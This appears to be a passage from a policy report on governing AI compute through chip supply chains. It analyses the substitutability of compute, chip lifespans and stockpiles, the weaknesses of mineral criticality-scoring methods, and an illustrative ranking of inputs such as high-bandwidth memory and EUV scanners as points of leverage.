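Developers could also get more out of the chips they have by hiring more researchers or using AI systems to do research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. Earlier work mostly had to assume a value. For instance, the growth model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets the elasticity between compute and scientists at 1.

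Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimizes its costs, its ratio of compute to staff should rise as wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity measures how strongly the ratio responds. They estimated it with a regression that allowed for permanent differences between companies.

The result depends on how they define the compute input:

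| Version of the analysis | Counting raw compute | Counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the raw-compute version, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it per employee, so compute and labor look like substitutes. The other version assumes that researchers need to test their ideas in experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive. By this measure, researchers and experiments look like strict complements. The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, and although a value below zero is impossible in the model, the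 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not change the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could. The assumption is especially damaging to the second version, which depends on measuring how many large experiments a company can run, because the assumption fixes that number. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but with different compute prices the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, where the inputs are complements. Cunningham and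 colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

More recent experience suggests that the elasticity is not close to zero. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. In an illustrative calculation with equal cost shares and fixed compute, unlimited labour could raise research effort by at most 19% if the elasticity were 0.2, and could double it only if the elasticity were 0.5 or higher. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later, and attributes part of the recent speed-up to AI progress having become easier.

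If AI research labour could fully make up for scarce compute, capping the number of chips would not stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, though they think it has been rising. For now, limiting compute growth should slow AI down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that halving the growth of compute would make the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grow about 45% more slowly, even if companies kept hiring at the same rate.

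### How the time horizon changes the answer

All these replacements become easier with time, but at very different speeds. The table gives illustrative judgements based on the evidence above and on Khan's earlier forecast for EUV.

| Replacement | When it could help | What the developer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Within months | Chips for experiments, good data and access to stronger models |
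| Another existing chip design | Within months, if capacity is free | The same factories, memory and packaging |
| Older lithography | At once where factories already use it | Many DUV scanners, with parts and servicing |
| A new factory | Two to four years | Scanners and other specialised machines |
| A rival EUV scanner | A decade or more | Its own supply of advanced optics and lasers |

If production of new chips stopped for six months, the elasticity of substitution between those chips and other sources of compute would be close to zero, although developers could get some more compute from chips already installed. Over five years, new factories and older processes could replace some of the lost supply, and better algorithms could matter even more. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years. If it increased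 tenfold every year, the same run would need only one chip after four years.

These projections are illustrative and assume that efficiency would keep growing at the same rate under the restrictions. Barnett does not count on that growth slowing, and expects that governments would have to lower any limit on training compute as algorithms improve. He thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He therefore argues that a halt lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on AI research.

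## Recycling, stockpiles and chips already installed

Control over an irreplaceable input gives little immediate leverage if its users can continue for years with what they already have. Mineral analysts account for this mainly by considering recycling. For AI computing, however, the chips already running in data centres matter much more than the metal that could be recycled from them.

### What the recycling rate measures

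Recycling lowers a mineral's supply risk because scrap gives manufacturers a source that mining and refining countries can't easily withhold. The end-of-life recycling input rate, which sets the size of the reduction in the EU formula, varies widely in the figures from Grohol and Veeh:

| Material | End-of-life recycling input rate |
|---|---|
| Lead | 83% |
| Copper | 55% |
| Platinum-group metals | 12% |
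| Helium, germanium | 2% |
| Rare earths, indium | 1% |
| Gallium, neon | 0% |

Platinum has a higher recycling rate than the platinum group as a whole. According to the study's summary, which uses a chart from 2020, recyclers recover more than half of platinum, and the recovered metal meets more than 25% of EU consumption. The second percentage is lower partly because demand grows while the metal is in use. If products last ten years and demand doubles in that time, perfect recycling would supply only half of what manufacturers need.

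Low recycling rates barely change the supply risk score. Grohol and Veeh attribute natural rubber's fall below the supply risk threshold mainly to a rise in its recycling rate from 1% to 5%. But that rise lowers the score by only 4%, while the change in the substitution index from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers it by 9%. The study's annex also gives rubber's recycling rate as 2%, not 5%.

### Reuse in place of recycling

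Melting down an AI chip recovers metal but not computing power, so the nearest equivalent of recycling for preserving computing power is to keep the chip running, repair it, or pass it to another user. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running LLaMA-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on second-hand data-centre chips that cost $60 each. It predicts that operators will phase out many of their chips about every three years, which would put millions on the market in each cycle.

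Chips usually move to lighter work as they age. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (CNN, 2025) cites experts who say a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do less intensive tasks for several more years.

Developers can also rent chips that are already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so a developer that couldn't buy new chips could still bid for many existing ones.

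For chips, the equivalent of a recycling input rate is the share of computing power supplied by resold chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold four years ago would have 1/39 of the computing power of those sold now. As an illustration, if every owner resold its chips after four years, resold chips would make up about 2.5% of the total supply, close to the rate for helium. For a buyer cut off from new chips, however, they could be most of the supply. The supply of resold chips will also grow quickly, because the much larger number sold in 2025 will be four years old in 2029.

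### Consumed, built-in and durable inputs

How soon a cut-off affects users depends on what happens to the input during use. The table illustrates this by sorting the six example inputs.

| Input | Type | How long users could continue without new supply |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | Consumed in production | Until stored gas runs out |
| Gallium | Consumed in production | Until stocks of metal and components run out |
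| High-bandwidth memory | Built into the chip | Assembly stops when stored memory runs out, but finished accelerators keep working |
| Advanced packaging | A service whose result stays in the chip | Assembly stops almost at once, but finished accelerators keep working |
| EUV scanners | Durable tool | Possibly years, with servicing and spare parts |
| Design software | Durable tool under licence | Until the licence expires |

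Gallium ends up inside a product, but it counts as a consumed input because the factory needs more of it for every batch. Memory is different because each accelerator needs it only once. Manufacturers package it with the processor, so an owner can't easily move it from an old accelerator to a new one.

A scanner's owner still needs the supplier's parts and technicians after delivery, so an overseer who withholds them can reduce existing production as well as limit its growth. It is hard to say how quickly the loss of servicing would affect a factory's output. TSMC's recent maintenance delays suggest some slack, but delaying a service is different from running for years without the maker's parts.

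### A simple stock model

The installed base, the stock of AI chips already delivered and working, changes from year to year like this:

Next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + new deliveries

If deliveries stop and 20% of the remaining chips retire each year, the share left after t years is 0.8^t, which falls to one half after about 3.1 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8).

Analysts need a common unit to apply the model, because a new chip does far more work than an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's maximum 8-bit operations per second by that of NVIDIA's H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Between 12 and 16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation takes.

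These estimates are rough, but they show that new deliveries add far more than retirements remove. About 13 million of the 20 million were delivered in 2025. If deliveries grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would reach about 33 million. If 20% of the old stock retired, the illustrative total at the end of 2026 would be 20 − 4 + 33, or 49 million. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retirements from its totals because it expects them to have little effect.

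The stock is also young. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023, though the early data omit some manufacturers. If all those chips had failed by the end of 2025, the world would have lost only about 8% of the total sold.

In the same model, a limit on factories would work slowly. If denying new scanners froze chip deliveries at 33 million H100 equivalents a year, the stock would still grow from 49 million to about 106 million in three years. It would stop growing only near 165 million, where retirements equal deliveries.

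### How long chips last

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. Critics quoted in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* consider two or three years realistic, while NVIDIA defends four to six. The dispute is mainly about company accounts, since expensive chips lose their value sooner if their lives are shorter, but lifespan also determines how long a supply cut-off would take to work.

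There is little direct evidence on how long chips last. Gulf News cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. The blogger Goedecke collects several reports of longer lives. Google says it still runs eight-year-old chips at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with NVIDIA's A100, a chip first made in 2020. Both companies have an interest in making chips look durable. One academic user reported losing less than 20% of a cluster in six years, or under 4% a year.

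Operators retire many chips for economic reasons while the chips still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an operator whose data centre has limited power can earn several times as much per kilowatt by installing newer chips. An old chip becomes worthless to its owner once its electricity and cooling cost more than its computing sells for.

That logic weakens when new chips are scarce. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, proposed using rental prices to test demand for old chips. H100 rents have risen, so demand is strong by that test. CNAS reports that Meta is extending the planned life of some older data centres because it can't buy new servers fast enough.

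A party cut off from all new chips would have even more reason to keep its old ones, so a retirement rate observed in normal times would overstate its losses. If only failures removed chips, and 9% failed each year, the stock would take more than seven years to halve, instead of three. Repairs could lengthen that time, while a shortage of spare parts could shorten it.

Assuming that a fixed share of chips retires each year also makes losses start too early when most installed chips are new. The next table compares this assumption with a case in which every chip lasts exactly five years. Both columns are illustrative, and the second assumes that deliveries grew 2.5-fold a year before they stopped.

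| Years after deliveries stop | Left if 20% retire each year | Left if every chip lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 64% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 85% |
| 4 | 41% | 61% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% |

Real chips would probably fall between the two. An overseer should still expect a cut-off to remove less computing power in its first few years than the simple model predicts.

### Old chips against a moving frontier

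Old chips lose importance much faster than they wear out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper about computing in space, combines the two effects in one formula:

Compute relative to the frontier = e^(−(λ + g)t)

Here λ is the rate at which chips fail permanently and g is the rate at which the best hardware improves. The formula also works if g is the growth rate of a rival's total stock. A 20% annual loss gives λ = 0.22, and 2.5-fold annual growth gives g = 0.92. The cut-off party's stock then halves relative to its rival's in about seven months, although it takes 3.1 years to halve in absolute terms. After two years, a party that started with the same computing power as its rival would still have 64% of its chips but only 10% of its rival's computing power.

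Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The 2023 amount would have been about 6% of the 2025 total.

Counting operations may even overstate how useful old chips are. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The measure for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

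How much old chips matter therefore depends on the overseer's aim. A coalition that wants to stay ahead of a rival can mostly ignore chips that are several years old, but one that wants to stop anyone from training a dangerous model has to account for them. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100 equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year. If chip production stopped everywhere, no rival would pull ahead, and the chips already installed would be all the computing power there was.

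### Stockpiles of parts and materials

The EU's supply risk formula has no term for stockpiles, although one purpose of the Critical Raw Materials Act, when the Commission's president announced it in 2022, was to build strategic reserves where supply is at risk. How long a reserve lasts equals the amount stored divided by the rate of use. In a fast-growing industry, that time shrinks even if nothing is withdrawn. If use grows 2.5-fold in a year, a reserve that would have lasted 12 months at the start of the year would last less than five at the end.

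Cheap inputs are the easiest to stockpile. In 2021, according to CNAS, carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion. Stockpiling those chips would have cost little by comparison. For the same reason, restricting gallium would put little pressure on a party that had enough warning to stockpile it. Helium is harder to stockpile because it gradually escapes from storage.

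High-bandwidth memory is expensive, and the current shortage leaves little to stockpile. Unlike gallium ingots, stockpiled memory also becomes outdated quickly. Each generation of AI chip contains much more memory than the last, so a stockpile will equip fewer new accelerators over time, and the memory may not fit their design.

Finished chips can form a stockpile too. Assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, about 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, at least twice what OpenAI was using. Most were probably awaiting installation. The cloud company CoreWeave said that installing new hardware took about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Even so, if an overseer halted deliveries, the number of working chips would rise for a while before it fell.

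An overseer needs records of stocks as well as sales. As a basic check, the opening stock plus deliveries, minus what users consume or retire, should equal the closing stock. Orders are a poor substitute for these records because customers who fear a shortage order more than they need, as chip buyers did after the pandemic.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inventories from these five companies would cover most of it. The remaining 29% would still be nearly 6 million H100 equivalents. Public information is less complete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Small owners are especially hard to count. Fortune (2025) cites a Yardeni Research note on networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and universities, but Yardeni couldn't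 establish how many chips these networks include.

Even past sales are uncertain. *DumpsterCluster* puts NVIDIA's shipments to data centres in 2023 at more than 3 million chips, while Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.3 million, possibly because they cover fewer products. National totals are even less certain because some chips are diverted across borders. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If 5% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were somewhere other than their recorded location, a million would be counted in the wrong country, about as many as Meta's frontier AI laboratory was using at the time.

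## How weights, aggregation and thresholds decide the ranking

An analyst who has measured concentration, replaceability and existing stocks still has to combine them into one ranking. Gallium is more concentrated than high-bandwidth memory, but AI developers would find memory harder to do without, so which one ranks higher depends on the weight given to each indicator. Mineral analysts have combined indicators in many ways, often with different results.

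### How far the methods disagree

*An Overview of Indicator Choice and Normalization in Raw Material Supply Risk* (Helbig, Bruckler and colleagues, 2021) compares 88 supply risk methods, the oldest from 1977. An earlier review by Achzet and Helbig (2013) compared only 15. The 88 methods use supply risk indicators 618 times, about seven each. After the reviewers gave a common name to indicators that measure the same thing, they had 98 distinct criteria in ten categories, plus 53 that fitted none of them. Concentration makes up 22% of the uses, geological scarcity 15% and political instability 12%. Lack of substitutes makes up only 4%, though many methods count it under vulnerability, which the review didn't cover.

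Schrijvers, Hool and colleagues (2020), in *A review of methods and data to determine raw material criticality*, tried to explain why criticality studies reach different results, and asked many of the methods' developers to describe their own choices. Gallium, cobalt, lithium, chromium, molybdenum, tantalum, tellurium and vanadium are highly critical in some studies and not critical at all in others. The results differ partly because the studies have different purposes. But studies with similar purposes also use different indicators, and many don't explain how a high score on an indicator would lead to a supply failure.

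Some of the disagreement arises before anyone calculates a score, from which materials are assessed and how they are defined. The British Geological Survey left helium out of its 2012 and 2015 risk lists for lack of data, so it could not have ranked as critical however risky its supply was. A 2010 US defence study assessed five forms of manganese and found only one of them critical. An assessment of "memory chips" would run into the same problem if it did not separate high-bandwidth memory from ordinary DRAM.

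Erdmann and Graedel (2011) found that major studies frequently identify the platinum-group metals and the rare earths as critical, even though they use different criteria. This agreement is some evidence that the results are sound, but the studies are not independent. Most draw on the same geological surveys and World Bank indicators, and Helbig and colleagues note that the common sources on recycling, substitution and by-products were up to a decade old by 2021. An error in one of these sources would affect many studies.

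### Weights and double counting

A weight expresses how much one source of risk matters compared with another. Analysts have little evidence for choosing weights. Helbig and colleagues cite a regression study in which Mayer and Gleich compared common risk indicators with later price changes and found that the indicators' effects varied by element. If so, no single set of weights is right for all materials. According to Schrijvers and colleagues, *Raw material "criticality"* (Frenzel, Kullik and colleagues, 2017) says more bluntly that many authors choose their indicators by gut feeling.

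Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the result then depends on how many indicators cover each topic. Suppose an assessor scores EUV scanners on two indicators, with 1.0 for concentration and 0.3 for how much AI computing would stop within two years. The average is 0.65. If the assessor then adds the largest supplier's market share as a third indicator, scanners score 1.0 on that too, and the average rises to 0.77. It rises because concentration now has two-thirds of the weight, not because the assessor has learned anything new about scanners.

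Two related indicators can still deserve to be counted separately if they measure different things. Chip-design software, for example, has a low concentration index by firm but a very high one by country. A simple test is whether an expert who knew one of the numbers would learn anything from the other.

Substitution is a harder case because it often appears on both axes of the criticality matrix. In General Electric's method, substitutes elsewhere in the market make a shortage less likely, while substitutes in the company's own products make one less harmful. The EU formulas make a similar distinction. Schrijvers and colleagues found no agreement on whether this counts substitution twice. It probably does when both axes rely on the same fact. For example, if a substitute lowers the score on each axis by 10%, the product of the two scores falls by 19%.

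### Turning measurements into scores

Before assessors can average a concentration index with a recycling rate, they have to convert both to a common scale, a step called *normalisation*. Helbig and colleagues found several formulas for the HHI alone. The Yale group uses a logarithm:

Score = 17.5 × ln(HHI) − 61.18

The constants make an HHI of 1,800 score 70 and an HHI of 10,000 score 100. Other methods divide the HHI by 100. A third approach gives zero to anything below 1,500 and squares the rest, which makes the highest values stand out. As an illustration, the table applies all three methods to four of the example inputs, with the squared scores rescaled to a maximum of 100.

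| Input | HHI | Logarithm | Linear | Squared above 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 72 | 20 | 4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 85 | 42 | 17 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 96 | 81 | 66 |
| EUV scanners | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three formulas put the inputs in the same order, but the gap between software and scanners is 28 points with one and 96 with another. Once a second indicator is added, the choice of formula can change the ranking, even with the same data and equal weights. Suppose software scores 90 on the second indicator and packaging scores 50. Software then has the higher average with the logarithm, by 81 to 73, but packaging has the higher average with the linear formula, by 66 to 55.

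Some methods set the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest values in their own sample, so a material's score depends on what else the assessor included. On such a scale, memory would score 27 among the four inputs in the table. Adding copper mining, with an HHI of 1,206, would raise memory's score to 34, and dropping software would lower it to zero, without any change in the memory market. This is a particular danger for compute because there is no agreed list of inputs to assess.

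Assessors disagree even about whether a high score on some indicators means more risk or less. Most methods that use the United Nations' Human Development Index treat a high value as a supply risk. One treats a low value as the risk, because a country with poor social conditions may introduce reforms that disrupt mining. Methods that use Yale's Environmental Performance Index are also split. Some are based on the assumption that strict environmental policy will restrict mining, and others on the assumption that it will prevent accidents that close mines. Both effects are plausible, so assessors who choose a direction are guessing which is stronger.

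### Averages that hide a weakness

Most weighted averages are *compensatory*, meaning that a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. For example, with equal weights, an input that scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9 on three indicators has the same average as an input that scores 0.7 on all three.

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average with the first indicator counted twice | 0.775 | 0.70 |
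| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Inputs A and B tie under the simplest rule. A ranks higher if the first indicator gets more weight, and B ranks higher under the two rules that penalise a weak spot. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, A would have the higher weighted average in only about 55% of cases.

The right rule depends on what the 0.2 measures. If it measures how well known the input's suppliers are, a low score is a minor problem that high scores elsewhere can reasonably offset. If it measures how hard the input is to replace, a low score means users could avoid most of the effect of a cut-off, so A's perfect score for concentration matters little.

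### Cut-offs and false precision

Governments usually want a list, so they use a threshold to sort materials into critical and non-critical. Schrijvers and colleagues say that choosing this threshold is not a scientific exercise. Officials may choose it to keep a new list comparable with the previous one, or to get a convenient number of materials on the list. Researchers generally prefer to report degrees of criticality.

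A sharp threshold does the most harm when scores are uncertain. Helium's economic importance score was only 0.1 above the threshold for the EU's 2023 list. If, for illustration, errors in that score followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be about a 31% chance that helium's true score was below the threshold. Yet helium appears on the list in the same way as gallium, whose supply risk score is almost four times the supply risk threshold.

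The usual remedy is *sensitivity analysis*, in which an assessor changes the data, weights or formulas and checks whether the conclusion holds. One form is Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges. The Yale group did this and plotted each metal as a cloud of possible positions instead of a point. Helbig and colleagues found that very few others do this kind of testing, so for most published lists nobody knows how many entries would stay on the list after a reasonable change of method.

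### Criticality as probability times damage

In classical risk analysis, a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 10% chance of losing €1 billion and a 1% chance of losing €10 billion both have an expected loss of €100 million. The criticality matrix looks like a chart of probability against damage. *Raw material criticality in the context of classical risk assessment* (Glöser et al., 2015) argues that most studies overlooked this connection and that analysts should therefore reconsider the matrix's coordinates and thresholds.

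If risk is probability times damage, points with the same risk lie on a curve, because a higher value on one axis offsets a lower value on the other. The EU's two thresholds mark off a rectangle instead. A material with a supply risk of 0.9 and an economic importance of 7.0 would stay off the list, although the product of its scores is 6.3, while helium is on the list with a product of 3.5. The Yale method measures distance from the origin, which gives a single high score more weight than the product does. With only two axes, a metal with scores of 90 and 10 is farther from the origin than one with 60 and 60, although its product is only a quarter as large.

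The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that charts divided into coloured boxes can put risks in the wrong order. In a simple chart with four boxes, probability and damage each run from 0 to 1, with dividing lines at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both values are above the line, "low" if both are below it, and "medium" otherwise. If more damaging events are less likely, so that probability always equals 0.75 minus damage, the chart ranks the risks backwards. An event with a probability of 0.35 and damage of 0.40 is "low", with an expected damage of 0.14, while an event with a probability of 0.65 and damage of 0.10 is "medium", with an expected damage of 0.065. Every "medium" event that fits this formula has less expected damage than every "low" one, so an official who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random.

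Among raw materials, supply risk may well tend to be lower where importance is higher. Metals with large uses, such as copper, tend to attract many producers, while a metal with small, specialised uses may have only a few. The stronger this inverse relationship, the less an assessor should trust a chart that sorts materials into a few boxes.

Frenzel and colleagues go further than Glöser's group, calling current assessments "fundamentally flawed", mainly because they ignore risk theory. They think many materials on the usual lists are probably not critical. They outline the theory for a replacement but leave the detailed method to others.

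Multiplying the existing scores would not fix them. A supply risk of 3.9 isn't a probability, and nothing suggests that a material with a score of 2 is twice as likely to run short as one with a score of 1. Schrijvers and colleagues warn that most methods were not designed for this kind of multiplication, so it could introduce new errors. To turn a score into a probability, analysts would need records of past disruptions and the indicator values that preceded them. They could also drop the scores and model the disruption directly.

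For an overseer, the equivalent of expected damage is the probability that a restriction would hold multiplied by the amount of AI computing it would stop. A restriction that would certainly fail has no value, however much computing depends on the input, but averaging the two terms could still give it up to half the maximum score.

### What defenders of the method reply

Many assessments are presented as only a first screening. A US government council, for example, used its list of potentially critical minerals to decide which ones to study more closely. An official with 80 candidates and a small staff can't model every market, and a rough score is a better guide than recent news coverage. That is a fair defence of rough scoring as long as the closer study takes place. But the EU's list is now part of a law, so being on it has consequences in itself.

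A screening should set its threshold low enough to let doubtful cases through, because missing a dangerous material defeats the purpose, while studying a harmless one only wastes some effort. Assessors should also be wary of any rule that lets one low score remove a candidate, unless they are confident about that score.

Another defence is that a public formula protects against bias. A government that spends money based on an assessment has to be able to justify the spending, and critics can check published figures more easily than an expert's opinion. One aim of the European Commission's 2017 revision was to rely less on expert judgement. Helbig and colleagues report that its stricter rule on substitutes raised the supply risk scores of many materials. Outsiders could see why those scores rose, but they cannot do this for every method, because some assessors keep their data confidential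 and others use so many intermediate scores and thresholds that the reviewers could not reproduce the results.

Schrijvers and colleagues suggest that order-of-magnitude estimates could be good enough for an initial screening. They also recommend publishing the separate indicators alongside any total, so that readers can apply their own weights. Neither recommendation needs better data, so a lack of data doesn't justify ignoring them. It is still the most persuasive excuse for doing so, because nobody has a reliable probability that gallium exports will stop next year, and an invented figure could give an assessment more authority than it deserves.

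### Ranking the six inputs

The six example inputs show how much these choices matter for compute. The ranking below is illustrative. The overseer is a coalition of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it wants leverage over AI developers elsewhere during the next two years. Each input has four scores from 0 to 1:

- **Control:** the share of world supply that the coalition could withhold.
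- **Irreplaceability:** how little of the lost input the developers could make up for by other means.
- **Reach:** the share of new AI accelerators that would go unbuilt if the input disappeared and nothing replaced it.
- **Traceability:** how much the supply records reveal about AI chips.

| Input | Control | Irreplaceability | Reach | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
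| Advanced packaging | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| EUV scanners | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chip-design software | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Helium | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gallium | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The control scores follow the market shares given earlier, except for helium, where 0.4 is a rough guess. Packaging's 0.9 is a minimum because it counts only TSMC's share. Gallium scores almost zero on control because China produces nearly all of it, even though its concentration index is close to the maximum. The other columns are judgements. Packaging scores lower than memory on irreplaceability because packaging capacity has recently grown much faster. Scanners and software score low on reach because existing factories and finished designs would remain usable for most of the two years.

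The ranking omits a fifth indicator, how far a restriction would spare users outside AI, because it would closely track traceability. Both are highest for inputs near the finished accelerator, so including it would count the same advantage twice. The coalition would still have to consider the harm to those users before acting.

The next table compares three rules. The third excludes any input that scores below 0.5 on control or irreplaceability, then averages reach and traceability for the rest.

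| Input | Average | Geometric mean | Exclusion, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 0.85 (1st) | 0.84 (1st) | 0.80 (2nd) |
| Advanced packaging | 0.83 (2nd) | 0.81 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| EUV scanners | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.54 (3rd) | 0.35 (3rd) |
| Chip-design software | 0.53 (5th) | 0.46 (4th) | 0.30 (4th) |
| Helium | 0.55 (4th) | 0.41 (5th) | excluded |
| Gallium | 0.23 (6th) | 0.11 (6th) | excluded |

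Memory and packaging take the top two places under every rule, though their order changes. Scanners are always third, and gallium never ranks above any other input. The order of helium and software also changes. Helium comes fourth when the scores are averaged because its high reach makes up for records that reveal almost nothing about AI and a supply that the coalition mostly doesn't control.

Some of these positions don't depend on the weights. Memory scores at least as high as scanners on all four indicators, so no set of weights can put scanners ahead. Scanners likewise score at least as high as software on every indicator, and every other input scores at least as high as gallium. These comparisons are the safest results a criticality exercise can offer, because they don't require an assessor to decide which indicator matters most. Packaging's lead over scanners does depend on the weights,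 but scanners would overtake it only if control and irreplaceability together had about 85% of the weight, with the rest split evenly between the other two indicators.

When averages are close, errors in the scores matter more to the ranking than the weights do. If each score could be wrong by 0.1, the gap of 0.025 between the averages for memory and packaging would not show which should rank higher. The gap between packaging and scanners would remain even if every packaging score were 0.1 too high and every scanner score 0.1 too low.

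Changing the time horizon has a larger effect. Schrijvers and colleagues observe that many methods combine indicators for the next few years with others for the next few decades, and that it is often unclear when the expected shortage would occur. Suppose the coalition looks five years ahead instead of two. By then, developers elsewhere might have built their own memory and packaging plants, so the irreplaceability of memory could fall to 0.4 and that of packaging to 0.3. The irreplaceability of scanners might fall only to 0.6, because a rival machine would take longer to build, and their reach could rise to 0.8 as the lack of new factories began to matter. Memory and packaging would then both average 0.75 and scanners 0.70, so the average barely separates them. The rule with exclusions removes memory and packaging, and would leave only scanners if software also became easier to replace.

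### Conditions that no other score can offset

The National Research Council's original definition required a critical mineral to lack satisfactory substitutes. The later EU formulas instead apply a discount of at most 20% or 30% for substitutes. The earlier approach suits oversight better, because withholding an input achieves nothing if developers can fully replace it within the period that matters, regardless of its concentration or reach.

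The main objection to a strict condition is that replaceability is a matter of degree. Chip-design software passes the test above with a score of exactly 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 would exclude it, so the rule brings back the problem of sharp thresholds. Strict conditions can also wrongly exclude materials when assessors apply them to the wrong indicator. The geometric mean makes every indicator a condition, because a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. Helium dropped off the US list this way because the US is not a net importer, though a country that isn't a net importer can still suffer from a helium shortage.

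Multiplication is a better way to handle irreplaceability. A score of zero still removes the input, but a score of 0.5 halves its value instead of determining the result alone. The product of irreplaceability and reach is also roughly the share of new accelerators that a complete cut-off would prevent. Using the two-year scores, this share is 0.72 for memory, 0.54 for packaging, 0.21 for scanners and 0.15 for software.

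Control is different because its effect isn't proportional to the share of supply controlled. A coalition with 40% of the world's helium could not stop 40% of a rival's chip production. The rival would buy from suppliers outside the coalition, and since chipmakers can afford to outbid most other users, it might lose almost nothing. Control should therefore be a pass-or-fail condition with a high threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, helium and gallium drop out, and packaging passes on TSMC's share alone. The sharp cutoff is still a weakness, so an assessor should report which inputs are close to it.

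Traceability shouldn't be added to the denial score, because it matters for monitoring and not for denial. Packaging records could help a coalition count accelerators even if rivals could soon replace the packaging service after a cut-off. With a combined score, an assessor can't tell whether a stage is a good place to stop production or a good place to monitor it. Separate rankings would avoid this problem. On the scores above, memory ranks first for denial and packaging ranks first for monitoring.

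## Disruption models as an alternative to indicator scores

For its 2025 list of critical minerals, the US Geological Survey (USGS) replaced indicator scores with a model that estimates how much the US economy would shrink if a given country stopped supplying a given mineral. This meant it didn't have to choose weights for the indicators. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) used an early version of the model and criticised earlier assessments for not expressing risk in ordinary economic terms, such as lost output or jobs. An official can compare a loss in dollars with the cost of a stockpile, which isn't possible with a supply risk score of 3.9.

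*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) describes the full model. For each of a large set of possible trade cuts, the model calculates the new price and quantity, simulates the effect on US industries, and weights the loss by the probability of the cut.

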